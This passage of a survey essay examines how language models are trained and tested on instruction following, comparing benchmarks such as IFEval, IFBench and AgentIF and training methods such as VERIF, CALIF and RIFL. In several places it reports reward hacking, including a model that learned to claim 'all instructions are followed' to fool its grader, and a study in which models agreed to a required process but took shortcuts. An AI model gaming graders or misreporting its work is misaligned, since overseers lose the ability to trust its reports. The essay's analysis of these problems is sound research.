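In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to include requests about tone or content in the training. Simple code checks the constraints it can (the "hard" ones), and a separate reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges whether the answer meets all those that require judgement (the "soft" ones). Each of the two checks gives a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is their average.

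The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To avoid absurd combinations, Peng and colleagues took existing requests with good answers, had a language model describe constraints that each answer already satisfied, and added these to the request. They based length limits on the answer's actual length. Each expanded request therefore had at least one good answer, which drawing templates at random cannot guarantee.

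After training with GRPO, the SFT version of Tülu 3 scored 84.5% on strict IFEval, up from 68.4%. Its score on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraint types, rose from 63% to 72%. The training data had only single-turn requests in English, but the model also improved on the third turn of a multilingual conversation test, from 40.3% to 54.0%. Its score for following system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. A second model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, gained nearly as much on IFEval but only two points on CFBench.

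The training data covered five types of constraint: length, keyword, format, content and style. When Peng and colleagues split the IFEval results by type, the model showed clear gains on most types, including some outside those five, and larger gains on the types covered in training. It showed no clear gain on rules about how an answer must start and end, or on rules about language, where it already scored 100%. The gains outside the five types support transfer to step 4, a new category, but the labels are broad. A constraint with a different label in IFEval, such as one about capital letters, could have appeared in the training data as "format".

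The researchers also trained the model with only one kind of check at a time.

| Training of Tülu 3 SFT | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 63% |
| Code for hard constraints, judging model for soft ones | 84.5% | 72% |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7% | 59% |
| Judging model for soft constraints only | 76.2% | 73% |

Trained on only hard constraints, which code can check, the model improved on IFEval but got worse on the broader test. Trained on only soft constraints, which have to be judged, it improved on both, even though IFEval consists entirely of hard constraints. Training on soft constraints seems to have helped the model follow hard ones, but not the reverse.

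About 78% of the constraints in the training set are soft, meaning that code can't check them, so the run with only code checks left out most of what each request asked for and gave the model much less to learn from. A fairer comparison would give both runs the same number of constraints. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the judging model can be biased or manipulated, and they suggest that rewards rose faster without the code checks partly because a judging model is easier to fool.

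### Ten versions of the same prompt

One way to test whether a model has learned more than the templates is to give it an unfamiliar constraint. Another is to make small changes to a familiar prompt, which changes the difficulty less. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, began with 48 IFEval prompts about length. They varied the number of words from 50 to 800 in steps of ten and gave the resulting 10,944 prompts to Qwen3-8B. Its success depended heavily on the number in the prompt. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts, although the second limit is easier to meet.

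They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. For a prompt that asks for a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words, the variants are of these kinds:

- Three express the same request in other words, which is step 2.
- Three add a harmless extra requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The score ignores whether the model meets it.
- Three change the constraint's values, for example to around 450 words, which is step 1. If a constraint has no values to change, they alter the task instead.

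The benchmark's main measure, reliable@k, is the share of groups of k related prompts in which the model passes every prompt. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest of the 46 models, dropped from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

A low reliable@10 doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails most prompts, because the measure depends on how failures are distributed across groups as well as on how many there are. Suppose model A passes nine of the ten versions in every group, while model B passes all ten in 90% of the groups and none in the rest. Both pass 90% of all prompts, but A's reliable@10 is 0% and B's is 90%.

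GPT-5's reliable@10 of 78.4% means that it failed at least one of the ten versions in 21.6% of the groups. If it failed exactly one in each of those groups, it passed 97.8% of all prompts, which is higher than its 95.9% on the originals. The fall of 18.3% is therefore compatible with variants that were no harder for GPT-5 on average.

Chance also lowers the score as k grows. A model that independently passed each version 95.9% of the time would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, of the groups. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures cluster in particular groups. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 0.4%, far below its actual 22.2%, so its failures cluster even more. A low reliable@10 shows that a model is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that rewording a prompt usually makes the model fail.

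Dong and colleagues scored the original together with the three variants of one kind. The results for each kind give a better idea of what causes trouble.

| Model | Original prompt | All four, reworded | All four, extra requirement | All four, changed values or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

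New wording hurt performance the least in all three models. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that models learn tricks, in which a model responds only to a template's exact phrases. Extra requirements and new values hurt performance more, perhaps because they change what the model has to write as well as what it has to read.

Faulty prompts could also lower the scores. One language model wrote the variants and another checked them. If 1 variant in 100 were still faulty, about 9% of the groups would be impossible to pass. The checker caught more than 99% of the faults that the researchers planted, and GPT-5's score shows that most groups can be passed, but small errors in the test lower this measure much more than they would lower an average.

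Dong and colleagues also tried to improve reliability through training. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, its reliability fell slightly. Fine-tuning on further variants of the IFEval prompts raised its reliable@10 to more than 45%. They had removed only exact copies of the test prompts from this second set, so the model was trained on prompts that closely resembled the test. The gain is clearly near transfer, and it gives no reason to expect the same reliability with a constraint from outside IFEval.

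The measure matters most when a single failure has serious consequences. A property company that sends thousands of slightly different repair requests through a model needs it to obey the same rule every time. A tenant writing one email cares more about the average, because it gives the chance that the email will come out right.

### How a new test becomes familiar

Scores on IFBench have risen quickly since 2025. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, which was also the top score in the middle of the year, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. IFEval scores are already close to the maximum. The best score on LLM Reference's list is 96.8%, and LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, scores 96.7%.

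Scores from different sources aren't strictly comparable. Liquid AI, the developer of LFM3, runs each IFBench prompt five times and averages the results under loose scoring, while other developers may use strict scoring or a single attempt. But differences in method couldn't explain the rise from scores below 50% in 2025 to 83%. Models have become much better at IFBench, though they may not have become better at unfamiliar constraints.

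An IFBench score can't show whether a model obeys constraints it has never seen, because the benchmark's constraints have been public since 2025. The release includes the templates and the code that checks them, so any developer can attach the same constraints to new requests and train on the results. Holding back the WildChat requests doesn't prevent this, and the usual search for copied test prompts wouldn't detect it, because only the templates would match. For a model trained this way, IFBench measures only near transfer.

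Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses 14,000 synthetic prompts with constraints that code can check, and its developers scored the model on IFBench during training. This is a sensible way to see whether training works, but if a team uses such scores to choose its data, settings and release version, the final score will partly reflect those choices. Choosing the version with the best score can also inflate the result through luck. If ten versions of a model all had a true score of 50% and their results on 300 prompts varied independently, the best would typically score about 54%.

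Researchers still use IFBench to test models on unfamiliar constraints, which can be justified when the training data is known. For example, *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) treats IFEval as familiar because its constraint types overlap with the training set, and IFBench as unfamiliar because its types do not. This classification applies only to that training run, so it doesn't extend to a commercial model whose training data is secret. Even for that run, it may be wrong if the starting model had already been trained on IFBench's constraints.

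One remedy is to keep the test private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave test sets that developers can't see more weight in its general index of model ability, to prevent gaming. The other is to keep writing new tests. On *ComplexIF* (2026), which spreads constraints over several turns of a conversation, the strongest of 14 models meets every constraint on fewer than half of the tasks that code can check, and most of the models pass fewer than 30%. The tasks are possible, since a strong model solved every one while the researchers were building the test. But as with IFBench in 2025, the new tasks are harder as well as unfamiliar, so either could explain the low scores.

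## What do real requests ask for that templates leave out?

IFBench uses requests that people sent to ChatGPT, but researchers wrote the constraints it adds to them. To learn which constraints people write themselves, we have to look at their original messages.

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WildIFEval* from a million chatbot conversations, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They took the first message of each conversation and removed coding tasks, toxic messages and messages that weren't in English. A language model estimated how likely each message was to contain constraints, and they kept the top 10%. Another model split each of these messages into separate constraints. The first version of the dataset has 11,813 requests, with an average of 3.25 constraints each. IFEval averages about 1.5, since 56.4% of its prompts have one constraint,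 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). IFBench averages about 1.1, based on the counts in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026).

Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight types. The last column compares these with IFEval's 25 templates.

| Type | Example | Closest IFEval templates |
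|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Don't name the competitor's brand | Required and forbidden words |
| Focus or emphasis | Concentrate on the economic impact | None |
| Length | At most 150 words | Numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs |
| Format and structure | Put the data in a table | Bullet points, sections, titles, JSON |
| Style and tone | Sound casual and polite | None |
| Persona and role | Answer as a yoga coach | None |
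| Editing | Simplify the text but keep its meaning | None |
| Quality | Make sure the answer isn't biased | None |

The two most common types of constraint are "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis", and both concern what the answer says. IFEval has no equivalent for the second and only a partial match for the first, because people usually want the answer to include an idea rather than a particular word. Searching for a forbidden word can also give the wrong result. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of how models develop ideas under constraints, notes that a word may appear in a proposal only because the proposal rules it out. For example, a design described as having "no pump" would fail a check that forbids the word "pump".

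Some templates also cover things that few people need. Three of the 25 concern capital letters, which most Indian scripts don't have. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of the test for 14 Indic languages, puts all three in a category called "English".

### How much could a program check?

The evidence is thin. Lior and colleagues print 22 sample requests with 90 constraints. On a generous count, a short program could check about 30 of them, and fewer than ten closely match an IFEval template. Eight of the 30 come from one student's request for a course timetable, and checking them would take a program written for that timetable. The samples are also meant to show the variety of the data, so they aren't a random selection.

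Two other figures come from constraints that users did not write. *Models Recall What They Violate* found that 104 of its 234 firm constraints (44%) contained a number that a program could test. The share was about 22% in the training set that Peng and colleagues built by describing existing answers. A program can therefore probably check only a minority of what people ask for, but none of these sources is good enough for a precise estimate.

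The checkable constraints in training data may also differ from those people write. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 checkable constraints from about 5,000 of Peng's prompts. Of these, 22% specified the number of paragraphs, 18% the opening words of the answer, and 7% the number of words. None of the 90 constraints in the WildIFEval samples specifies a number of paragraphs.

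WildIFEval is an imperfect record of how people use language models. Lior and colleagues kept only the requests most likely to contain constraints, so their data can't be used to estimate how often people include them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may be testing the models rather than using them, and some of the longest requests are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The conversations date from April to August 2023, as Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) note in *SEQUOR*. Other collections are selective in different ways. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains 1,024 tasks picked from over a million conversations because they were challenging.

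### A poem that meets every constraint

One person in WildIFEval wanted a poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted but ends up loving his family. The table lists what they asked for and some other things they probably wanted.

| Requirement | Stated? | Could a short program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The poem has 16 lines | Yes | Yes |
| It mentions the puppy's black spots | Yes | Roughly, by searching for the words |
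| The new family speaks at least two lines | Yes | Only that there are quotation marks, not who is speaking |
| The puppy goes from nervous to loving | Yes, as part of the task | No |
| Something happens to change his mind | No | No |
| It is pleasant to read aloud | No | No |
| It suits whoever will read it, perhaps a child | No | No |

Here is the start of an invented answer:

> The puppy was nervous. He had black spots.
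> "Come here," said his new mother.
> "Good dog," said his new father.
> He loved them.
> He loved them.

If the last line repeats until there are 16 lines, the poem satisfies all three constraints that WildIFEval lists for this request, including the change from nervous to loving. The person would still reject it, because nothing in the poem explains the change and most of it is one sentence repeated. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that they score the constraints rather than the task, so this poem could get full marks.

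A longer list of criteria would catch this poem. But the last requirement in the table depends on who the poem is for, which isn't stated in the request.

### What people leave unsaid

Many requests contain no explicit constraints. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat. For each request, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail. The checklists can therefore include requirements the user never mentioned.

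One WildChat user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of movement and coordination, affects someone who commands firefighters at an incident. The checklist for this request has five items, including that the answer should cover several effects, flow logically and be concise. The user stated none of these three, and the checklist has no program to check any of the five. Another user asked only for a sentence with the word "dense". A program can check for the word, but a person or a model has to judge whether the sentence makes sense. The checklist items are a model's guesses about what the users wanted.

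*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured what happens when a prompt leaves requirements out. For three tasks, the researchers collected 60 plausible requirements and built an automatic check for each, which people validated. They then wrote prompts that stated different subsets of the requirements and tested the answers against both the stated and unstated ones. The models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when a developer updated the model. Stating every requirement in one prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models followed the long list less well.

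Templated training gives a model no practice at guessing constraints the user hasn't stated, because every constraint that earns a reward is written in the prompt. For example, a program that checks for commas can't reward a model for leaving the lease out of a tenant's email.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often work out what they want as a conversation goes on. Canaverde and colleagues tested this with constraints from real conversations, such as giving only snarky answers or using no pronouns. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and had a language model judge every answer. The model received three constraints at the start of some conversations. In others, it received one at the start and another after every five or ten turns.

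Averaged over the 11 models, accuracy fell by 38% between the first and last turns when all three constraints came at the start and by 63% when they came one at a time. These figures aren't a fair comparison, because the second kind of conversation begins with only one constraint and so starts out easier. It is fairer to compare accuracy after the third constraint arrives, when both kinds of conversation have three in force. From that point, the models did worse when the constraints had come separately. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level and then declined again.

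Even this test leaves out much of what people ask for. Canaverde and colleagues dropped constraints that their judging models disagreed about too often, such as a request for a creative answer. They also excluded constraints on content because these were harder to extract and applied to fewer tasks, but the two most common types of constraint in WildIFEval concern content.

### Instructions much longer than a request

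Businesses often put a language model inside a product and steer it with a system prompt, which the user may never see. If the model can also use tools, for example to search files or send messages, developers call it an agent. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from public code and 10 from industry. GPT-4o drafted user requests for each agent, and people rewrote them to resemble real ones, so only the system prompts come from real use.

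The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words, and the longest has 15,630. In the same comparison, IFEval's prompts average 36 words. Each AgentIF instruction has 11.9 constraints on average, and some of these are of kinds that IFEval doesn't include:

- Tool constraints limit which tools the model may use and how it may use them.
- Conditional constraints apply only in certain cases, such as formatting rules for answers that use headings.
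- Example constraints are implicit in sample answers, so the model has to work out the pattern.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, makes a similar point about real work, where one rule often depends on another.

GPT-4o satisfied 58.5% of the individual constraints in AgentIF, but scored 87.0% on IFEval. It satisfied only 35.1% of AgentIF's conditional constraints. The best of the 15 models followed every constraint in 27.2% of the instructions. That is far more than we would expect if failures were independent, so they must cluster in certain instructions, as they did on IFEval++. Long instructions are likely to have more of the failures, since Qi and colleagues found that performance fell as length increased.

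Newer models do better, but the gap between IFEval and AgentIF remains. *SEIF* (Ren, He et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.1% on IFEval and 66.1% on AgentIF. The IFEval score counts a prompt only if the model satisfies every constraint in it, while the AgentIF score gives credit for each constraint separately, so the gap would be larger if both tests were scored the same way. As with IFBench, though, difficulty could explain part of the gap.

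### Instructions about how to do the work

Sometimes a person cares how the model arrives at an answer. An auditor may want it to open fifty files one at a time, because a quick pass over all of them could miss something. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave six models instructions like this and checked their tool-call logs to see what they did. Under the default wording, none of the models followed the instruction in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times but took a shortcut each time.

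The models could often do what Shin wanted. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. Compliance also varied by task, from 97% for keeping an audit trail to 4% for masking private information. Shin attributes this to training that rewards text without observing behaviour. That is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because they changed the instructions and tools, not the models' training. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

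Reading the answers did little to help people detect the shortcut. Nine people who saw only the text identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin argues that no reader could do this reliably, which must be true whenever both methods lead to the same answer. Shin also planted errors in the files, which can show whether a model looked at a file but not whether it opened the files separately.

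The programs that check IFEval's constraints also can't check whether a model followed a required process, because they receive only the finished answer. A developer could reward a model for following a process by checking a log of its steps, but would need a different kind of training environment.

### Does a better score mean a better answer?

A test is reliable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if the result supports the conclusion people draw from it. IFEval is very reliable, because a program always counts commas the same way. But people use its score as evidence of general instruction following, and consistent counting doesn't justify that conclusion.

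In one example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, a user wanted a short greeting translated into Spanish, and a program checked whether each answer was in Spanish. The program gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. A judging model gave them 95 and 0. Even if the program had identified the language correctly, it would have accepted any Spanish sentence, whether or not it translated the greeting.

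Models used as judges can check more of what people want, but they make more mistakes. In the first version of WildIFEval, people agreed with the judging model on 15 of 20 answers. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be from about 50% to 90%.

Despite its narrow range of constraints, IFEval ranks models in nearly the same order as WildIFEval does. Lior and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 on Kendall's tau, which means that the two tests put about 95% of pairs of models in the same order. But WildIFEval's ranking correlated even more closely, at 0.96, with that of MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Large models tend to beat small ones on almost any test, so these correlations may mostly reflect general ability. They also don't show whether raising one model's IFEval score would improve its answers to real requests.

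A small model can also outscore a larger one on IFEval but do much worse on writing tasks. Ren and colleagues report that VERIF-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Peng's project, beat GPT-4o on IFEval by 87.1% to 84.8%. On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, it scored 50.8 to GPT-4o's 75.5.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports a training experiment that addresses the question of preference more directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of answers ranked by a reward model, which imitates human preferences. They tried two, Skywork and ArmoRM. AlpacaEval is the percentage of times a judging model prefers the tested model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4, and the last column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

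| Training | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 75.0% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 75.8% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 73.8% | 37.6% | 38.1% |

With both reward models, the AlpacaEval score rose while the strict IFEval score fell. With Skywork, however, the loose IFEval score rose slightly, so much of the strict loss may come from opening lines or formatting marks that broke a rule but that many readers wouldn't mind. Preference and constraint following can move in opposite directions, but the size of the conflict here depends partly on how strictly IFEval checks the responses.

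None of these comparisons can show whether IFEval scores track user satisfaction, because none includes judgments from the people who made the requests. They also don't cover IFBench. In a better study, people would see answers to their own requests from two copies of a model, only one of which had been trained on templated constraints, and say which answer they would use.

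## Does the training improve answers to requests written by people?

Several teams have tested trained models on requests written by people, but none had the people who wrote the requests judge the answers. Most used expert-written requests, which are on step 6 of the ladder, and a few used prompts from real users and had a model judge the answers. The results suggest that rewarding a model only for passing a program's checks does little to improve answers to such requests and sometimes makes them worse. Training on the same templates seems to help somewhat when the reward also accounts for the rest of the answer.

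### Two synthetic training sets compared

Goldstein and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 180 steps on either IFTrain, with its templated constraints and a reward that depends only on the checks, or their own dataset, LIFT-Train. LIFT-Train has 34,258 tasks, each asking for a document on a topic from a list of important Wikipedia articles. Most tasks include an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the section on history must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. It must also trace the event back to its first official tournament, and a language model judges whether it does. Because the reward covers content, a model can't get a high reward by stringing keywords together.

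Both datasets are synthetic, so this experiment can't show whether training on human requests would work better than training on either. A script and a language model produced LIFT-Train's outlines and constraints.

Two of the tests, AdvancedIF and the English version of ComplexBench, use instructions written by people. The latter has about 1,150 instructions with roughly four constraints each.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
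|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% (+5.2) | 72.3% (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% (+16.0) | 27.8% (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% (+2.8) | 82.2% (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% (−1.8) | 40.1% (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% (−0.8) | 32.7% (+0.3) |

For the transfer ratios, the trained test is the one that each dataset was built to improve.

| Training | Gain on its own test | Ratio for AdvancedIF | Ratio for ComplexBench |
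|---|---|---|---|
| IFTrain | 16.0 (IFBench) | −1.8 / 16.0 = −0.11 | −0.8 / 16.0 = −0.05 |
| LIFT-Train | 39.9 (LIFT-Bench) | 0.9 / 39.9 = 0.02 | 0.3 / 39.9 = 0.01 |

If we use IFEval as IFTrain's own test instead, its ratios become −0.35 and −0.15. Both are still negative, but their size depends heavily on the denominator.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that IFTrain makes the model worse on the distant tests and that LIFT-Train makes it slightly better. The differences are too small to give much confidence in either conclusion, and the table has no confidence intervals. If each conversation counts as a pass or a fail, and we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% margin of error for a change on AdvancedIF's 1,645 conversations is about 3.4 points either way. For ComplexBench it is nearly four. The safest reading is that neither dataset had a detectable effect on the expert-written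 requests, despite large gains on its own test.

The two datasets differ in topic, format and answer length as well as in reward. To narrow down which difference matters, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a "flat" version of LIFT-Train, which has no outlines and looks more like IFTrain. This avoided the collapse in answer length that they saw under IFTrain, but they don't report that model's results on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench.

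The gains from LIFT-Train did carry over to a new format within its own benchmark. Qwen3-32B scored 60.4% on the flat tasks before training, 80.5% after training only on tasks with outlines, and 89.6% after training on both kinds, so training only on outlined tasks gave about two thirds of the gain. Training only on flat tasks gave a little under half of the gain on outlined tasks. But the same pipeline wrote all these tasks and the same model judged them, so the test tasks were much closer to the training tasks than AdvancedIF's are.

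### The same templates with a different reward

A second experiment changed the reward but kept the training prompts the same, which makes its results easier to interpret. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* used 95,373 prompts with constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. The researchers trained each of five model set-ups twice, once with a reward for passing the checks and once with that reward plus a small bonus, a method they call CALIF.

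The bonus depends on how natural an answer would be without the constraints. Before training, the model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one without them. A frozen copy of the model then calculates the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, given the request without the constraints. These two values normally set the lower and upper limits of a range. During training, an answer that passes at least one check earns an extra 0.1 if its value falls within the range. An answer below the range keeps only its reward for the checks. An answer above it gets no reward at all, because the researchers found that rewarding high probability without a limit led the model to repeat itself.

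In the landlord example, "heating heating heating" is an unlikely reply to a request for an email, so it would probably get no bonus, while the proper email probably would get one. The bonus is only 0.1, but under GRPO that is enough to separate two answers that pass the same checks.

The researchers tested all the models on AdvancedIF's complex single-turn requests.

| Model | Before | Checks only | Checks and bonus |
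|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1% | 12.4% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 23.9% | 23.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 41.1% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7% | 28.4% | 32.9% |

Training with the checks alone raised the average score by 18.0 points on IFBench but lowered it by 0.7 on AdvancedIF, a transfer ratio of −0.04. With the bonus, the gain on IFBench was smaller, at 7.7 points, but the AdvancedIF score rose by 3.5, a ratio of 0.45.

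The other tests gave a similar result. Across AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and a third test, FollowBench, the models trained with the bonus beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained on the checks alone did so in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, since they come from five models and several measure the same answers in different ways. The researchers averaged scores over three rounds of evaluation, but this doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

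ComplexBench sorts its criteria by type, so one test can show both near and far transfer. With the checks alone, the average score rose by 2.6 points for format, the type closest to the training. It fell by 4.3 points for lexical criteria, 3.9 for semantic criteria and 6.3 for "utility" criteria. An overall score could hide this difference, because an answer may follow the requested format better and still be less useful.

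This experiment is the best evidence that templated constraints can help with requests written by people. It also suggests that the reward is a bigger obstacle than the artificial wording of the constraints. But no reported variant rewards likelihood without the constraint checks, so some of the gain may come from encouraging natural answers rather than from practice with constraints.

### Training on requests from paid writers

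If the problem is that templates are unlike real requests, one remedy is to train on requests that people wrote. He and colleagues did this with a method called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), using prompts written by workers hired through Surge, a data vendor. Having the workers write a rubric for every prompt would have been expensive, so the researchers trained one model to write rubrics and another to grade answers against them.

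An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion in the rubric and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. To address this, He et al. trained the grader on human judgements and added a criterion against such claims to every rubric.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | After RIFL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
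| AdvancedIF, complex single requests | 60.7% | 66.4% | +5.7 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier turns | 51.0% | 56.4% | +5.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4% | 51.5% | +9.1 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4% | 58.1% | +6.7 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4% | 40.3% | +2.9 |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% | +0.1 |

AdvancedIF is the near test here because Surge's workers wrote both its prompts and the training prompts. MultiChallenge, the more distant test, has 273 multi-turn conversations with human-written rubrics and tests whether a model keeps track of what the user said earlier. The gain was 6.7 points on AdvancedIF and 2.9 on MultiChallenge, a transfer ratio of 0.43. But 2.9 points is only about eight conversations, and the margin of error for the difference between two independent sets of answers is about eight points, so the true ratio could easily be zero.

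Llama 4 Maverick's IFEval score hardly changed, but it was already 90% and had little room to improve. We therefore can't tell from this result whether training on requests written by people helps models follow templated constraints.

The gain also depended on how the researchers turned the rubric into a reward. When they gave partial credit for each criterion met, the AdvancedIF average was 53.6%, only 2.2 points above the starting model. They report an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but its three category scores average 52.8%, so one of those figures must be wrong. Training on requests written by people is evidently not enough to guarantee a large improvement, even on a test written by the same vendor's writers.

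Such gains can be small and uncertain. *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 320 of AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts and tested it on the other 81. The average share of criteria met rose from 75.6% to 79.5%, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The standardised effect was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.51). The paper also used the 81 test prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which probably made the gain look a little larger.

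### Nine hundred expert-written tasks

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains from purely expert-written data. Specialists wrote both the requests and the rubrics. Most of the tasks resemble office work, such as drafting business documents or making schedules. Each rubric has 10 to 40 criteria, some of which cover things the request doesn't state. Before writing the criteria, the specialists restated what the user wanted and why. In one example, a person asks for help with Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article about economics. A list of beginner's vocabulary would satisfy the literal request but wouldn't help that person.

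Mehta and colleagues trained a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these tasks. The reward was the share of criteria that an answer met, according to a judging model. On tasks held back from training, this share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as the score of a model with roughly sixty times as many parameters that had not had this training. The model also improved on two outside tests.

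| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% | +8.4 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% | +10.1 |
| MultiChallenge, instruction retention | 23.6% | 45.7% | +22.1 |
| MultiChallenge, self-coherence | 33.5% | 44.0% | +10.5 |
| MultiChallenge, inference memory | 59.5% | 65.3% | +5.8 |

The largest gain was in instruction retention, which tests whether the model still follows an earlier instruction later in the conversation. This is surprising because every training task had only one turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that following twenty requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive in one message or build up over several. That is plausible, and such a skill would help the tenant who wants no commas "from now on". But the model also had the most room to improve there. The researchers leave MultiChallenge's fourth category out of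 their table. It rose by only about two points if the overall score is a plain average of the four categories.

The transfer ratios are 8.4/15.5 = 0.54 for AdvancedIF and 10.1/15.5 = 0.65 for MultiChallenge. These are far higher than the ratios for IFTrain or LIFT-Train, but the numerator and denominator of each are in different units. The score on the held-back tasks is the share of criteria met, while an AdvancedIF answer passes only if it meets all of them. With about eight criteria in each conversation, and assuming they are independent, a rise from 28.2% to 36.6% means that the chance of meeting each criterion rose from about 85% to 88%. The AdvancedIF ratio calculated from that rise would be closer to 0.2.

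Mehta and colleagues also trained the model only once, with one random seed, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much the gains would vary. They had no copy trained on templated constraints, so their study can't show that expert-written tasks work better than templates. A comparison with a copy trained for general quality would have helped too, because any further reinforcement learning with a competent judge might have produced some of the improvement.

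The researchers also work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data and benefits if such data works well. Surge supplied the annotators for AdvancedIF too, so the two datasets may share habits of phrasing, kinds of task and ideas about what makes a good criterion. AdvancedIF is therefore probably closer to the training data than the researchers suggest when they describe it as an independent test with different rubric authors. A separate team built MultiChallenge, so the larger gain there is better evidence of far transfer.

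### Do other kinds of training improve conversations too?

Models have also improved on MultiChallenge after quite different training, so a gain there doesn't prove that expert-written data is necessary. *PlanningBench* (2026) describes training on synthetic planning problems with verifiable answers. The average score on three tests of instruction following, including MultiChallenge, rose from 38.7% to 45.8%. Most of the gain came from Collie, a test of writing under constraints, where the score rose by nearly 15 points. The other two tests therefore rose by an average of about three points.

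*Rufus-Air* reports some of the largest improvements. During its instruction-following stage, scores rose from 31.1% to 55.8% on MultiChallenge and from 45.5% to 62.9% on AdvancedIF. In part of the training, a program checked answers to synthetic prompts, and in the other part, a language model graded answers against rubrics. Some rubrics covered whether an answer respected a preference the user had stated several turns earlier, which is very close to what MultiChallenge tests. *Rufus-Air* doesn't report separate results for the two kinds of data, so the program-checked prompts may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

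Another result suggests that developers may not need program-checked rewards even to do well on program-checked tests. For the language model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), preference training with a judging model did as well on IFEval as reinforcement learning with a program's checks, and came within two points of it on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to several turns and languages. This comparison concerns the source of the reward rather than the source of the requests, but it weakens the argument that templates are the only practical way to teach precision.

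### Constraints taken from real prompts

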